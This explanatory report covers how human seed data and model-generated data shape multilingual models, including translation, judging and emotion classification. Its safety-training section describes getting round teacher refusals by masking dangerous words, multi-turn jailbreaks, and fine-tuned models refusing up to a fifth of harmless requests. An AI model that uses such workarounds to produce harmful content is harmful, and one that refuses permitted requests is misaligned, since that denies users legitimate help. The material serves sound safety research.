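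The researchers then applied their advice to Tagalog, which they had kept out of the study. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on 10,000 examples and tested it on FilBench, a set of Filipino tasks.

| Source of the training examples | FilBench score |
|---|---|
| Public Tagalog datasets | 47.24 |
| GPT-4o mini as teacher | 47.67 |
| Gemma 3 27B as teacher | 49.52 |
| Gemma 3 27B as teacher, 25,000 examples | 49.73 |

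Part of the gain may come from using a teacher and a student from the same model family, which also helped with Qwen and OLMo models. The public datasets are a poor substitute for human-written data because much of their text was also machine-translated. The experiment doesn't show how well a student would do if trained on 10,000 pairs written by Tagalog speakers.

One of the researchers, a native speaker, also rated 50 examples from each of three teachers without knowing which teacher wrote them. On a scale of 1 to 5, Gemma's Tagalog scored 4.1 for fluency, GPT-4o mini's 2.8 and Aya Expanse's 2.5. Aya Expanse, whose 23 languages don't include Tagalog, still scored higher than GPT-4o mini on cultural accuracy, by 3.3 to 2.7, which suggests that a model can have some knowledge of a country without writing its language well.

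### Rewriting translated requests

A translated request keeps its English subject even if the wording is perfect. *The Art of Asking* tests whether a teacher can repair this before it writes the answer. The researchers, at Cohere, took English requests from real users and translated 10,000 into each of twelve European languages, from German and Spanish to Latvian, Basque and Welsh. Gemma 3 27B then rewrote each request in one of three ways. Applied to the flood example, the rewrites might look like this:

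- Naturalness: "Our basement's under water. How do we get it dry?"
- Cultural adaptation: "The floodwater got into our ground floor after the typhoon. How do we dry it out?"
- Difficulty: "Our ground floor flooded and the power is out. Draw up a three-day plan for a family of five, say what we must throw away and why, and list your assumptions."

Gemma answered the rewritten requests, and the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the resulting data, mixed with other instruction data. The last column of the table is for an equal mix of culturally adapted and harder requests. For the last two rows, GPT-4.1 compared each model's answers with those of the model trained on plain translations.

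| Test | Plain translation | Naturalness | Cultural | Difficulty | Cultural and difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions translated from English | 52.5 | 53.1 | 57.9 | 54.5 | 57.2 |
| Local exam questions | 47.0 | 46.9 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 51.8 |
| School mathematics | 56.2 | 56.5 | 66.0 | 65.1 | 67.3 |
| Translation (automatic score) | 78.6 | 79.1 | 80.5 | 81.6 | 81.0 |
| Hard chat requests, % won | – | 57.7 | 65.7 | 61.8 | 67.7 |
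| Creative writing, % won | – | 63.8 | 66.1 | 64.6 | 66.9 |

Better wording alone barely improved results on the first three tests. Changing the content helped much more, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that missing local knowledge did more harm than translation errors. The gain from difficulty is harder to interpret because answers to the harder requests were 2.2 times as long, so those students trained on about twice as much text. Length can't explain the gain from cultural adaptation, because answers to the adapted requests were slightly shorter than answers to plain translations.

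People compared answers to only 80 creative writing prompts, in German and Spanish, and preferred the mixed model. For Welsh and Basque, the only evidence is automatic scores and GPT-4.1's preferences. The method needs a model that already handles the language to some degree. The researchers didn't test it on languages that no model supports, and they say bootstrapping from existing models won't work there.

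### Models as labellers and judges

In *Universal NER v2* (Blevins, Mayhew and colleagues, 2026), volunteers and three language models followed the same guidelines to mark the names of people, places and organisations in text. Their labels were compared using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if a labeller misses names or marks too many. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 0.497 against a human annotator, while two people who labelled the same text averaged 0.741 against each other.

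People don't reach 1 either, because some names are ambiguous. In "Downing Street denied the report", Downing Street is an organisation, but on a map it is a place. Agreement between people on organisations ranged from 0.44 in Korean to 0.84 in Czech. The gap between models and people may have narrowed since, as all three models date from 2025 and two were cheap versions. The researchers also didn't try to improve the instructions for the models.

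Other studies report much better agreement, and the reason is often that everyone was reading English. In *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a model sorted exam questions from many countries into four categories according to their regional content, and two people repeated the task on 100 questions. The model gave the same label as a person 79.5% of the time. Four categories produce some agreement by luck, about 25% here, and Cohen's kappa removes it:

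kappa = (0.795 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 0.727

Kappa is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The two people agreed with each other slightly less, at 0.676. But they read English translations, so the result shows that the model understands the categories and reveals little about how well it reads Telugu or Georgian.

*M-GATE* (2026) avoids judging in a small language by having models translate English text into it and back. Several judge models then compare the two English versions. Agreement among the judges, on a similar chance-corrected measure, was 0.90 for Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, 0.85 for Guarani and 0.67 for French. The corrected figure is higher for Dzongkha because bad and good translations are easy to tell apart, not because the judges are better at the language. They gave identical scores less often for Dzongkha than for French (68%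 against 76%). A round trip can hide errors, since a model may write bad Dzongkha and still recover the English from it.

Models do worse when they have to judge text in the language itself. *MENLO* asked models to rate how native-like chatbot answers sounded in 47 language varieties, and compared the ratings with those of native speakers. The speakers agreed closely with one another, at 0.84 on the same kind of measure. GPT-4.1 picked the same outcome as people (first answer better, second better, or a tie) 42% of the time when it graded each answer alone, and 59% when it saw both together. A random guess would be right a third of the time.

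Training a judge on thousands of human ratings closed most of this gap, and the best tuned model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. When the researchers used one of their tuned judges to improve a small model, model judges estimated the improvement to be 0.6 points larger than people did.

Human ratings can themselves be an unreliable standard. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (2026), Estonian speakers rated model-written dialogues, and their agreement was only 0.39 for coherence and 0.32 for fluency. A model can hardly be expected to agree with the raters more than they agree with one another. The judge models also ranked systems for coherence differently in Estonian than in Finnish or Hungarian, although the dialogues were generated in the same way.

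Researchers often use models as judges without checking their accuracy. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used models as judges in multilingual work and found that eight never compared the judge with people or with known answers. Three of those eight judged low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yorùbá. One team built a judge for five languages but checked it only in English, where the check was least needed. In studies that tested judges directly, agreement with people fell in Bengali and Odia, and GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people did, most of all in lower-resource languages and non-Latin scripts. A developer who relies on such a judge will therefore tend to overestimate how good the model is in Odia.

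### An emotion classifier that nobody checked in 20 languages

Borisov (2026), in *Multilingual Multi-Label Emotion Classification at Scale with Synthetic Data*, built a classifier for eleven emotions in 23 languages without any human-written training data. A language model wrote 50,000 short texts in each language, from English to Swahili and Punjabi, with prompts adapted to each culture. The Japanese prompts, for example, encouraged references to social hierarchy. Software removed repetitive texts, and other classifiers checked whether the labels fitted. (Borisov gives a total of 1.15 million texts, but the paper's counts for each emotion account for only about half of that.)

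The best model scored an F1 of 0.868 on a test set covering all 23 languages. That test set was synthetic too, so the score mainly shows that the classifier learned to recover the labels in the teacher's texts. Human-labelled tests were available in three languages:

| Test | F1 of the best large model |
|---|---|
| Synthetic test, 23 languages | 0.868 |
| English Reddit comments, labelled by people | 0.534 |
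| Arabic tweets, labelled by people | 0.503 |
| Spanish tweets, labelled by people | 0.466 |
| English tweets, labelled by people | 0.436 |

Part of the drop comes from differences between the tests, which use other sets of emotions. The classifier may also assign several emotions where people chose one. When scored only on whether it ranked the right emotions highest, it matched one classifier built specially for English and came close to another on most measures. This shows that it did learn to recognize emotions from synthetic data.

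For the other 20 languages, nobody knows how far the score would fall. Borisov acknowledges that there was no formal human evaluation of the data. A Swahili speaker might find that the texts labelled "contempt" read as polite disappointment, or that no one in Mombasa expresses gratitude in the words the texts use, and the synthetic test would not reveal it. At the rates in Artemova and colleagues' worked budget for emotion labels, having five people label 1,000 texts costs 2,750 dollars, so doing this in all 20 languages would cost only 55,000 dollars.

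### Safety training in many languages

Training a model to refuse harmful requests requires examples of harmful requests and good refusals, and the refusals are easier to produce. In 2024, Cohere's lab used a model to generate refusals to 1,360 prompts in each language and trained Aya 101 on them. In human evaluations in three languages, the share of harmful answers to harmful requests fell from 89–90% to 4–11%. Performance on other tasks fell slightly.

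Harmful requests are harder to make, because a safety-trained teacher model refuses to write or even translate them. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) avoids these refusals by having a model remove the dangerous word before translating. For example, "Where can I buy heroin in this city?" becomes "Where can I buy ___ in this city?", with a note that the gap held an illegal drug. The model translates this harmless sentence, then makes up to three versions in the target language by filling the gap with another illegal drug, with something innocent such as cough syrup, and, where one fits, with a drug that people in that country would know. The innocent version matters because a model trained only on refusals may start refusing everyone who asks where to buy something.

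This turned 2,500 English prompts into about 1.8 million in 44 languages for training, and another 200 into a test set in 60 languages. The collection is called MSafeTemp. The test showed that checking only in English can be misleading. Olmo 3.1 32B, an open American model, gave no harmful answers to the original English prompts, but 13.7% of its answers to the translated ones were harmful. Llama 3.3 70B did worse in English, where 13.0% of its answers were harmful, compared with 5.3% for the translated prompts.

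The researchers then trained four small instruction-tuned models on the data. In the table, each cell gives the percentage before and after.

| Model | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | School mathematics solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 6.0 | 80.2 → 72.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 76.2 |
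| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 68.5 |

After training, all four models gave fewer harmful answers, including in languages outside the training set, though Apertus 1.5 gave few to begin with. Their losses in usefulness were larger than those reported for Aya. Olmo refused a fifth of harmless requests, and all four models got worse at mathematics, perhaps partly because of the ordinary instruction data mixed in. Another model judged whether the answers were harmful, whereas people had judged Aya's.

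People played only a small part in MSafeTemp. Fluent speakers with safety expertise gave 600 ratings in 11 languages and scored the prompts 4.4 out of 5 for naturalness. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, often because a toned-down request still sounded harmful to them. Other safety datasets divide the work between people and models differently. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) describes Aya Red-teaming, the oldest human-written dataset in the table, as the first human-annotated collection of adversarial prompts in eight languages. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) explains how XSafety was made, and *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents RabakBench, which covers the languages of Singapore.

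| Dataset | Languages | Where the prompts came from | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Red-teaming (2024) | 8 | People wrote them | Wrote and labelled the prompts |
| XSafety (2023) | 10 | Existing safety datasets, translated by machine | Proofread the translations twice |
| RabakBench (2025) | Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil | A model expanded real unsafe web posts | Verified the translations, while models voted on the labels |
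| MSafeTemp (2026) | 60 | Models adapted English prompts | Rated a sample |

Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited 20 datasets for their coverage of Hausa, Swahili and French, and found that some text described as written by native speakers was machine-translated English. Measures of agreement between annotators were missing most often for the language with the fewest resources, sometimes because the researchers wanted to spare people repeated exposure to abuse. One project handled Hausa and Swahili identically, but only the Swahili material met the project's own translation threshold. None of the Hausa or Swahili data on self-harm or sexual content came from native speakers.

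Onuoha and colleagues connect these gaps to how models behave. They cite tests from 2026 in which translating a harmful request into a low-resource language mostly no longer drew harmful answers, but spreading the request over a conversation still did 42 to 71% of the time. MSafeTemp consists of single requests, so training on it prepares models for the attack that developers have already largely blocked.

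### What a student inherits

Developers often assume that a teacher model cannot pass on abilities it lacks. Miranda and colleagues' results fit this assumption, since teachers scored higher in languages with a larger share of Common Crawl, but with only six languages the evidence is suggestive at best. If the pattern holds, teacher-made data helps least in languages with little web text, which need it most.

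In *The Art of Asking*, a student model trained on Gemma's answers scored up to 69.8 for translating into Welsh, while Gemma itself scored 62.3. This doesn't refute the assumption that a student can't outperform its teacher, because the student had a second teacher. Cohere's own translation model, which scored 79.2 on the same test, had translated the English requests into Welsh. In Basque and Latvian, where the translation model was no better than Gemma, no student matched Gemma. The student may also have learned Welsh in pretraining or from its other instruction data. The result suggests that a developer should pick the best available model for each step rather than one model for everything.

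A model trained on another model's text can easily inherit its weaknesses in style, which are hard to measure. GPT-4o mini's Tagalog was rated 1.3 points out of 5 below Gemma's for fluency, yet the student trained on it scored less than 2 points out of 100 lower on FilBench. A model can pass most of such a benchmark with clumsy Tagalog. The Estonian raters also found model-written dialogues logical but too formal, with phrases that seemed translated from English, and thought some sounded like a competent foreign learner.

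Using a single teacher model also makes the data less varied. When Gemma made requests harder, it tended to add the same kinds of constraints, and the share of distinct word sequences in the requests fell from 0.88 to 0.77. Cultural adaptation left this share almost unchanged, so mixing the two kinds of request recovered some of the variety. MSafeTemp limits repetition by filling each gap with many different words, but all its prompts derive from a few thousand English ones.

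Filtering, developers' usual answer to bad examples, works well on gross failures. Language identification catches answers in the wrong language, and a fluency measure catches near-gibberish, such as much of Llama 3.1 8B's Arabic. The language filter in *The Art of Asking* left only 5,287 of almost 10,000 harder requests in Basque, compared with more than 9,500 in German. The student trained on the remaining Basque examples still translated worse than the one trained on plain translations, scoring 58.8 against 61.4. The filter had removed text that wasn't Basque but could not measure the quality of the rest.

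Detecting subtler errors requires a judge model that is better at the language than the teacher, and a small language may have no such model. Even a capable judge from another company can have the same weaknesses as the teacher. A judge model had approved every harmless prompt in MSafeTemp before the human raters saw it, yet the raters disagreed with about a third of the labels.

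## How much a small amount of human data changes a model

Seed data comes from people who know the language, so it avoids the weaknesses that a student model inherits from its teacher, but there is very little of it. Developers fine-tune models on it, put a few examples in prompts, and use it to train language identification programs. They also use it to build a first system for translating into English, which can then produce more translation pairs by back-translation.

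Translators charge by the word, so a developer has to decide which words to have translated. The main public seed sets reflect different choices.

| Dataset | Text that people translated | English words per language | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATITOS (2023) | A list of about 4,000 common words and expressions | 4,500 | About 170 |
| NLLB-Seed (2022) | About 6,000 sentences from Wikipedia | 137,000 | About 40 |
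| SmolSent (2025) | 863 sentences from the web, edited by hand | 12,000 | 81 |
| SmolDoc (2025) | 66 to 584 short documents by a language model | 12,000 to 107,000 | 100 |
| MeDLEy (2026) | 606 paragraphs by linguists | 34,000 | 109 |

SmolSent and SmolDoc are the two halves of SMOL, and Caswell and colleagues see them as the next steps after GATITOS. A word list such as GATITOS improves a weak translation system the most for the least money, but the gains soon level off because single words carry so little information. Sentences carry more information but repeat common words the model has already learned. Documents carry still more information, with even more repetition.

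### Covering words

SmolSent is meant to fix gaps in vocabulary. A model that has seen little of a language often confuses words that appear in similar contexts, such as the names of two animals. Caswell and colleagues therefore wanted the fewest sentences that would contain the most useful words. Their target list was the English side of GATITOS and the 2,500 most common words in an English web crawl.

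Finding the smallest set of sentences is too slow for a large collection, so the software uses a greedy method. It scores each sentence by the share of its words that are still on the target list. It then picks the highest-scoring sentence, crosses that sentence's words off the list, and scores the remaining sentences again.

Suppose the list has ten words: *mother, sells, fish, market, sick, child, cold, water, night* and *rain*. The collection has five sentences.

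| Sentence | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother sells fish at the market. | 4 of 6 = 67%, taken | | |
| A sick child needs cold water at night. | 5 of 8 = 63% | 5 of 8 = 63%, taken | |
| Mother gave the child water. | 3 of 5 = 60% | 2 of 5 = 40% | 0% |
| The rain was cold. | 2 of 4 = 50% | 2 of 4 = 50% | 1 of 4 = 25%, taken |
| Rain fell on the market all night. | 3 of 7 = 43% | 2 of 7 = 29% | 1 of 7 = 14% |

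Three sentences totaling 18 words cover the whole list. "Mother gave the child water" scored well at first, but the other sentences made it redundant.

If the collection also contained the string "Mother sells cold fish night market child rain", the method would take it first, because all eight of its words are on the list and it scores 100%. The sentence about the sick child would then supply the other two words, and the method would finish with only 16 words to translate. This is a better result by the method's own measure, but a translator could not sensibly translate the first string.

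A grammatical sentence can rarely outscore such a string, because it needs words like "the" and "at", which no longer add to the score once the method has covered them. The web has plenty of these nonsense strings, which Caswell and colleagues call honeypots. One that the method favoured was "Sell hand mood situation connect proper decision today spread true." The method also favours very short sentences, since "Cold rain" would score 100% too.

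They solved both problems by involving a researcher in the selection. In each round the software showed the 20 highest-scoring sentences. The researcher chose some, edited them if necessary, and deleted junk from the collection. So that longer sentences could also rank highly, the software used a second kind of score as well, such as the logarithm of the percentage multiplied by the number of new words. On that score "Cold rain" gets 9.2 and the sentence about the sick child gets 20.7. The researcher edited the sentences only once, in English, which improved the source text for all 81 languages. Caswell and colleagues note that a language model could now do part of this work.

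The finished SmolSent set covers 99.6% of the target list in about 12,000 words. Random web sentences with the same total number of words cover only 50.4%. Matching SmolSent's coverage would take 57,578 random sentences, or 877,000 words. At 19 cents a word, that would raise the price per language from about $2,300 to $167,000.

Better coverage doesn't guarantee a much better model. In the trial on nine better-resourced languages, which used existing translations without any editing, the greedy method scored 31.7 on chrF, only slightly above random selection at 30.5. Two more elaborate methods, which tried to balance variety and quality, did worse than random selection, scoring 30.0 and 27.5.

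Set cover failed completely for longer documents, where honeypots were a bigger problem. For SmolDoc, Caswell and colleagues had a language model write the documents instead. Each prompt combined random elements, such as one of 600 topics, a tone or tense, a few words to include, and a role like a mother talking to her son. They read more than 1,000 of these documents, edited them, and threw out the bland ones, especially those that called something complex and said there was no easy answer. Software then repeatedly removed the document that added the least new wording, which ranked the documents from most to least useful. Five languages with many speakers, including Hausa and Yoruba, got all 584 documents, while 34 others got only the top 66.

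### Covering grammar

Alastruey and colleagues chose the text for MeDLEy by its grammar. A model can know the Marathi word for "house" and still not know how to say "in my house", which Marathi expresses with an ending on the noun. Spanish uses a preposition (*en mi casa*), and Swahili has a special form of the noun (*nyumbani kwangu*). No source text can contain the grammar of 109 languages, but almost every language has a way to say where a thing is. If the source text says where things are, the translations should contain whatever grammar each language uses for it.

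The team listed 61 such features in 18 categories, including tense, negation, politeness, questions and ways of showing how the speaker knows something. It aimed to use each feature at least 45 times, and the linguists did so for 50 features and came close for nine. The team dropped the other two midway because they did not carry over reliably into other languages. The linguists also worked from a checklist of smaller items, such as an idiom, a slang term, an abbreviation and an emoji.

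The team analysed the English versions of four seed sets by software to compare their grammar.

| Share of the English text | NLLB-Seed | SmolSent | SmolDoc | MeDLEy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person ("I", "we") | 3% | 18% | 21% | 32% |
| Second person ("you") | 0% | 15% | 10% | 14% |
| Commands and requests | 0% | 15% | 3% | 9% |
| Negated clauses | 7% | 7% | 8% | 14% |

NLLB-Seed has by far the most text per language of the four, but it has almost no examples of one person talking to another, because encyclopedias don't address their readers. A model fine-tuned only on it would get few examples of commands such as "Do not wait" or "Take a relative with you". SmolSent has more commands than MeDLEy, even though nobody chose its sentences for their grammar.

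The approach depends on linguistic features surviving translation. The team checked ten features in 120 paragraphs that linguists had written in Russian or Spanish. Commands always survived translation into English, and the past tense survived more than 90% of the time. Unusual word order, which both languages use for emphasis, survived in 18% of cases from Russian and in none from Spanish. But when translators put the English versions of the Spanish paragraphs into Russian, a third of these cases had unusual word order again. Translators into a small language can therefore restore some features that the English text lacks. This evidence comes from three large European languages, and the team could not run the same check on most of the 109 languages.

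### Fine-tuning Gemini on SMOL

Caswell and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, to translate from English and tested it on existing translation benchmarks. Each column of the table covers a different group of languages, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

| chrF, from English | 80 languages in SmolSent | 73 languages in SmolDoc | 38 languages in both that older translation systems also cover |
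|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, no SMOL data | 35.6 | 36.9 | 40.2 |
| Ten SMOL examples in the prompt | 37.7 | 39.3 | 41.3 |
| Fine-tuned on SmolSent | 38.3 | 38.8 | 40.6 |
| Fine-tuned on SmolDoc | 35.3 | 39.5 | 41.2 |
| Fine-tuned on both | 38.9 | 40.5 | 41.8 |
| Fine-tuned on both and GATITOS | 39.4 | 41.0 | 42.1 |
| Google Translate | – | – | 43.2 |

All the human data together raised the average by 1.9 to 4.1 points. SmolSent and SmolDoc each gave about 2.7 points on their own languages, although SmolDoc has four times as many words per language.

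Putting examples in the prompt requires no training. For each sentence to translate, the software searched SMOL for ten English sentences that shared as many runs of characters with it as possible, and added them to the prompt with their translations. A run counted only a quarter as much once one chosen example contained it, and a ninth as much once two did. This is the idea of set cover again, applied to a single sentence. Ten random examples did much worse.

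Caswell and colleagues describe the results of fine-tuning and of prompting with examples as very close. On the same data, prompting gave about two-thirds of the gain from fine-tuning, for instance 2.1 points instead of 3.3. The fine-tuned models gained nothing more from seeing examples, which suggests that both methods supply the same information. A small language community can therefore benefit from its seed data without the money or skill to train a model, including with commercial models it cannot change. The benefit depends on the model, as ten examples raised GPT-4o's scores by more than 4 points but Gemini 2.0 Pro's by less than half a point.

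The averages hide enormous differences between languages. These are the scores before and after fine-tuning on both halves of SMOL:

| Language | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ewe | 3.0 | 39.1 | +36.1 |
| Ga | 22.7 | 45.8 | +23.1 |
| Dombe | 19.1 | 40.2 | +21.1 |
| NKo | 0.2 | 17.7 | +17.5 |
| Bambara | 30.8 | 34.2 | +3.4 |
| Wolof | 30.3 | 31.4 | +1.1 |
| Hausa | 54.5 | 51.1 | −3.4 |
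| Chichewa | 55.0 | 49.9 | −5.1 |
| Kituba | 56.6 | 47.2 | −9.4 |

Scores rose in 49 of the 88 languages and scripts tested and fell in 39. Among the 38 languages in the last column of the earlier table, half improved. Their average gain was 1.6 points, or 0.7 without Ewe.

Most of the losses were in languages that the model already translated fairly well. Fine-tuning may have pulled it towards one translation company's spelling and style, or made it lose some of what it had learned. Caswell and colleagues say they used a simple training method and did not try to optimise it. A developer could avoid many of these losses by fine-tuning only on languages in which the model starts out weak.

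Even the largest gains don't necessarily mean that the model learned a language from seed data. Gemini 2.0 Pro, the larger model in the same family, scored 39.5 in Ewe without any SMOL data, almost the same as the smaller model after fine-tuning. The smaller model had probably learned a good deal of Ewe in pretraining, and the seed data helped it use what it had learned. In Dombe, spoken in southern Africa, people's translations did supply something the models lacked. None of the general models scored above 19.2 without help, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 39.5 with ten examples in the prompt.

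### Too many copies of the same English sentence

Seed sets usually pair the same English text with every language, which causes problems when a model is trained to translate into English. Caswell and colleagues first trained Gemini to translate both from and into English, and it got worse at everything. With 115 language pairs, the model had to produce each English sentence about 115 times in a single pass through the data, so it memorised the sentences instead of learning to translate. The researchers dropped the into-English half of the training and left the problem for others to solve.

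Alastruey and colleagues suspect the same effect in a later experiment. They took 20 of the hardest languages for their 1,600-language model, such as Mooré, Shan and Yucatec Maya, and gave the model more data for each, ranging from word lists and Bible verses to MeDLEy paragraphs. They tried fine-tuning on this data, retrieving examples from it for each prompt, and doing both. They repeated the experiment on the original Llama 3.1 8B, from which they had built their model.

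| chrF++, 20 hardest languages | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.35 | 20.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned and with retrieved examples | 20.11 | 27.94 |
| 1,600-language model | 24.12 | 29.92 |
| The same, fine-tuned | 28.91 | 29.03 |
| The same, with retrieved examples | 26.79 | 36.18 |
| The same, fine-tuned and with retrieved examples | 29.25 | 36.67 |

Fine-tuning improved the 1,600-language model's translation into these languages but slightly worsened its translation into English. The harm was much greater for five languages with more resources, including Swahili and Burmese, where the score fell from 48.43 to 42.69. Retrieved examples improved translation in both directions, particularly into English, and they can't make the model memorise anything because they don't change it.

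Ordinary Llama improved a great deal with both methods together but still scored lower than the 1,600-language model did with neither. The developers of the 1,600-language model had already trained it on text and translations in more than a thousand languages, much of it machine-made. They had also doubled its vocabulary of word fragments so that it would split words in small languages into fewer pieces. In a separate test on a smaller model, the new vocabulary alone raised the average score for translation out of English from 17.8 to 22.5. That gain is larger than Gemini's gain from SMOL, though the two tests used different models and languages.

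### How fast the gains shrink

Alastruey and colleagues also measured how much a model improves with more seed data. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on different amounts of SMOL and MeDLEy in Bambara, Luganda, Mooré, Wolof and Yoruba, training a separate model for each language and direction. They tested the models on BOUQuET, a set of short paragraphs that linguists wrote from scratch in several languages.

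The table gives average chrF++ scores and the gain per 100,000 tokens added since the previous row. The token counts appear to be totals for the five languages, because otherwise MeDLEy would have about 15 tokens per word. The first gain from English, for example, is (20.08 − 8.49) ÷ 2.15 = 5.4.

| Seed data | Tokens | From English | Gain per 100,000 | Into English | Gain per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
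| None | 0 | 8.49 | | 14.45 | |
| A sample of SmolDoc | 215,000 | 20.08 | 5.4 | 18.74 | 2.0 |
| All of SmolDoc | 800,000 | 25.07 | 0.9 | 23.06 | 0.7 |
| SmolDoc and MeDLEy | 1,310,000 | 26.98 | 0.4 | 27.44 | 0.9 |
| SmolDoc, MeDLEy and SmolSent | 1,540,000 | 28.12 | 0.5 | 29.04 | 0.7 |

For translation from English, the first 215,000 tokens improved the model more than ten times as much per token as those added later from MeDLEy and SmolSent. At about three tokens per word, the first 215,000 tokens come to about 14,000 words per language, which is close to the size of SmolSent. For translation into English, the gain was smaller at first but then held steady at 0.7 to 0.9 points. Back-translation requires a system that translates into English, so a developer building one has more reason to keep paying for data.

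The early gains into English are less certain than they look. Alastruey and colleagues also scored the translations with MetricX, a trained metric on which lower is better. Llama's score into English worsened from 10.44 without seed data to 12.66 after the first 215,000 tokens. It beat its starting score only with at least 1.31 million tokens, and then only slightly. For translation from English, MetricX scores improved at every step, as chrF++ scores did.

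The team also compared the datasets at equal size, with 215,000 tokens of each.

| chrF++ on BOUQuET | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| SmolDoc | 20.08 | 18.74 |
| SmolSent | 18.16 | 18.74 |
| MeDLEy | 19.60 | 20.39 |

MeDLEy was best for translation into English, and SmolDoc was slightly better for translation from English. The ranking at the top was the same on a second benchmark in each direction. The comparison can't show whether the 61 features were responsible, because MeDLEy also differs in its source languages, kinds of text and translators.

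Spelling may have mattered more than grammar in some languages. The team repeated the experiment with NLLB-200, which already covered all five languages. Training on SmolDoc, which spells Mooré inconsistently, lowered the model's Mooré score from 34.33 to 17.78, and training on MeDLEy lowered its Wolof score from 33.56 to 24.32. A published sample of MeDLEy's Wolof has *wah* and *meunuma* where the standard spelling is *wax* ("say") and *mënuma* ("I can't"). Such spellings lower the chrF++ score of even a good translation. A community with an agreed spelling should ensure translators follow it before paying for more text.

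On average, NLLB-200 gained little. With all three datasets, its score rose from 31.75 to 34.73 when translating from English and from 39.43 to 42.90 when translating into English. Even without seed data, it translated from English better than Llama did with all 1.54 million tokens. Seed data could help it much more in the 79 MeDLEy languages that it doesn't cover, but there were no suitable tests in those languages.

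Alastruey and colleagues conclude that a few thousand human-translated sentences rarely improve a model much, and that ordinary fine-tuning may not be enough to teach it a language from so little data. They point to research on giving models structured information about a language, such as descriptions of its grammar, as one way to get more from a small dataset. They still call MeDLEy essential to training their final model. But they fine-tuned that model on MeDLEy, SMOL and a much larger set of general instructions at once, so the modest improvements from this stage can't be attributed specifically to MeDLEy.

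### Human data in a large mixture

Developers who train a model on instruction data have to decide how often it should see the few human examples among millions of others. The standard early test is *Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024), which describes how Cohere's lab trained Aya 101. The lab had about 203 million examples available but could train on 25 million. The volunteers' Aya Dataset supplied only 199,500 examples, less than 1% of that 25 million.

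They tried three mixtures, which gave the human examples different shares.

| Source | Human-heavy | Translation-heavy | Template-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples by volunteers | 25% | 10% | 20% |
| Existing datasets put into templates | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Machine-translated examples | 45% | 70% | 30% |
| Times the model saw each human example | 31 | 13 | 25 |

When human examples made up 25% of the training mixture, they filled 6.25 million places, so the model saw each one about 31 times. This much repetition seems to have done harm, as this mixture reportedly had the lowest average scores of the three. Adding the human data at a low weight, however, improved answers to open-ended questions.

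The comparison is a weak test of how much human data is worth. All three mixtures repeated the human examples many times, and the human-heavy one had only five percentage points more of them than the template-heavy one. The main difference between those two was that the human-heavy one had fewer templates. The starting model, mT5, was also already old in 2024. A safer conclusion is that a project can't make 200,000 human examples as useful as six million by repeating them, since the SMOL experiments found the same danger in repeating English sentences.

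Speech developers have used a gentler way of favouring small languages. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained speech models on 4.3 million hours of recordings in more than 1,600 languages, sampling each language in proportion to the square root of its share of the data. If one language has 10,000 hours and another has 100, the model trains on the larger one ten times as often instead of a hundred times.

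### A new language from a handful of recordings

Keren and colleagues used those models to build a speech recogniser for more than 1,600 languages, over 500 of which no earlier system had covered. They also wanted speakers of other languages to be able to add their own. Adding a language normally takes many hours of transcribed speech, an expert and expensive computers.

In ordinary training, a speech recogniser hears one recording and learns to produce its transcript. This model instead received several recordings in one language with their transcripts, then had to transcribe another recording in the same language. After training this way on a large number of languages, it had learned the general skill of working out from a few examples how a language's sounds correspond to its spelling.

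A speaker of an unsupported language can then record a few sentences, write them down, and give the recordings and text to the model along with the speech they want transcribed. The model doesn't change. If the speaker has more examples than fit in the model's input, software can pick those closest in sound or meaning to the new recording, much as SMOL's software searched for similar sentences. At the speed of Diarra and colleagues' Bambara transcribers, writing down five ten-second recordings would take about half an hour.

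Keren and colleagues describe the quality as reasonable but lower than that of a fully trained system. The method also relies on earlier human work, since the full system learned from 120,710 hours of transcribed speech in 1,690 languages. Meta commissioned 3,350 of those hours, about ten in each of 348 languages, from native speakers whom local organisations recruited and paid. A language unlike any in the training data will probably gain less from a few recordings.

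### Budgets measured in hours

Other researchers have asked what people can do in a fixed time, which is often the real limit when a language has few available speakers. In *Learning a Part-of-Speech Tagger from Two Hours of Annotation* (2013), Dan Garrette and Jason Baldridge gave a linguist two hours to label words in Kinyarwanda and Malagasy as nouns, verbs and so on. The linguist could either label words in running sentences or go through a list of words and note which labels each could take. Software then used unlabelled text to extend these labels to words the linguist had not reached.

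In a follow-up the same year with Jason Mielens, they found that the word list was the better use of time, provided the software was good at spreading the labels. An hour spent on a list covers more distinct words than an hour spent on sentences, which largely repeat the same common ones. For translation, GATITOS has the same advantage as a first data purchase.

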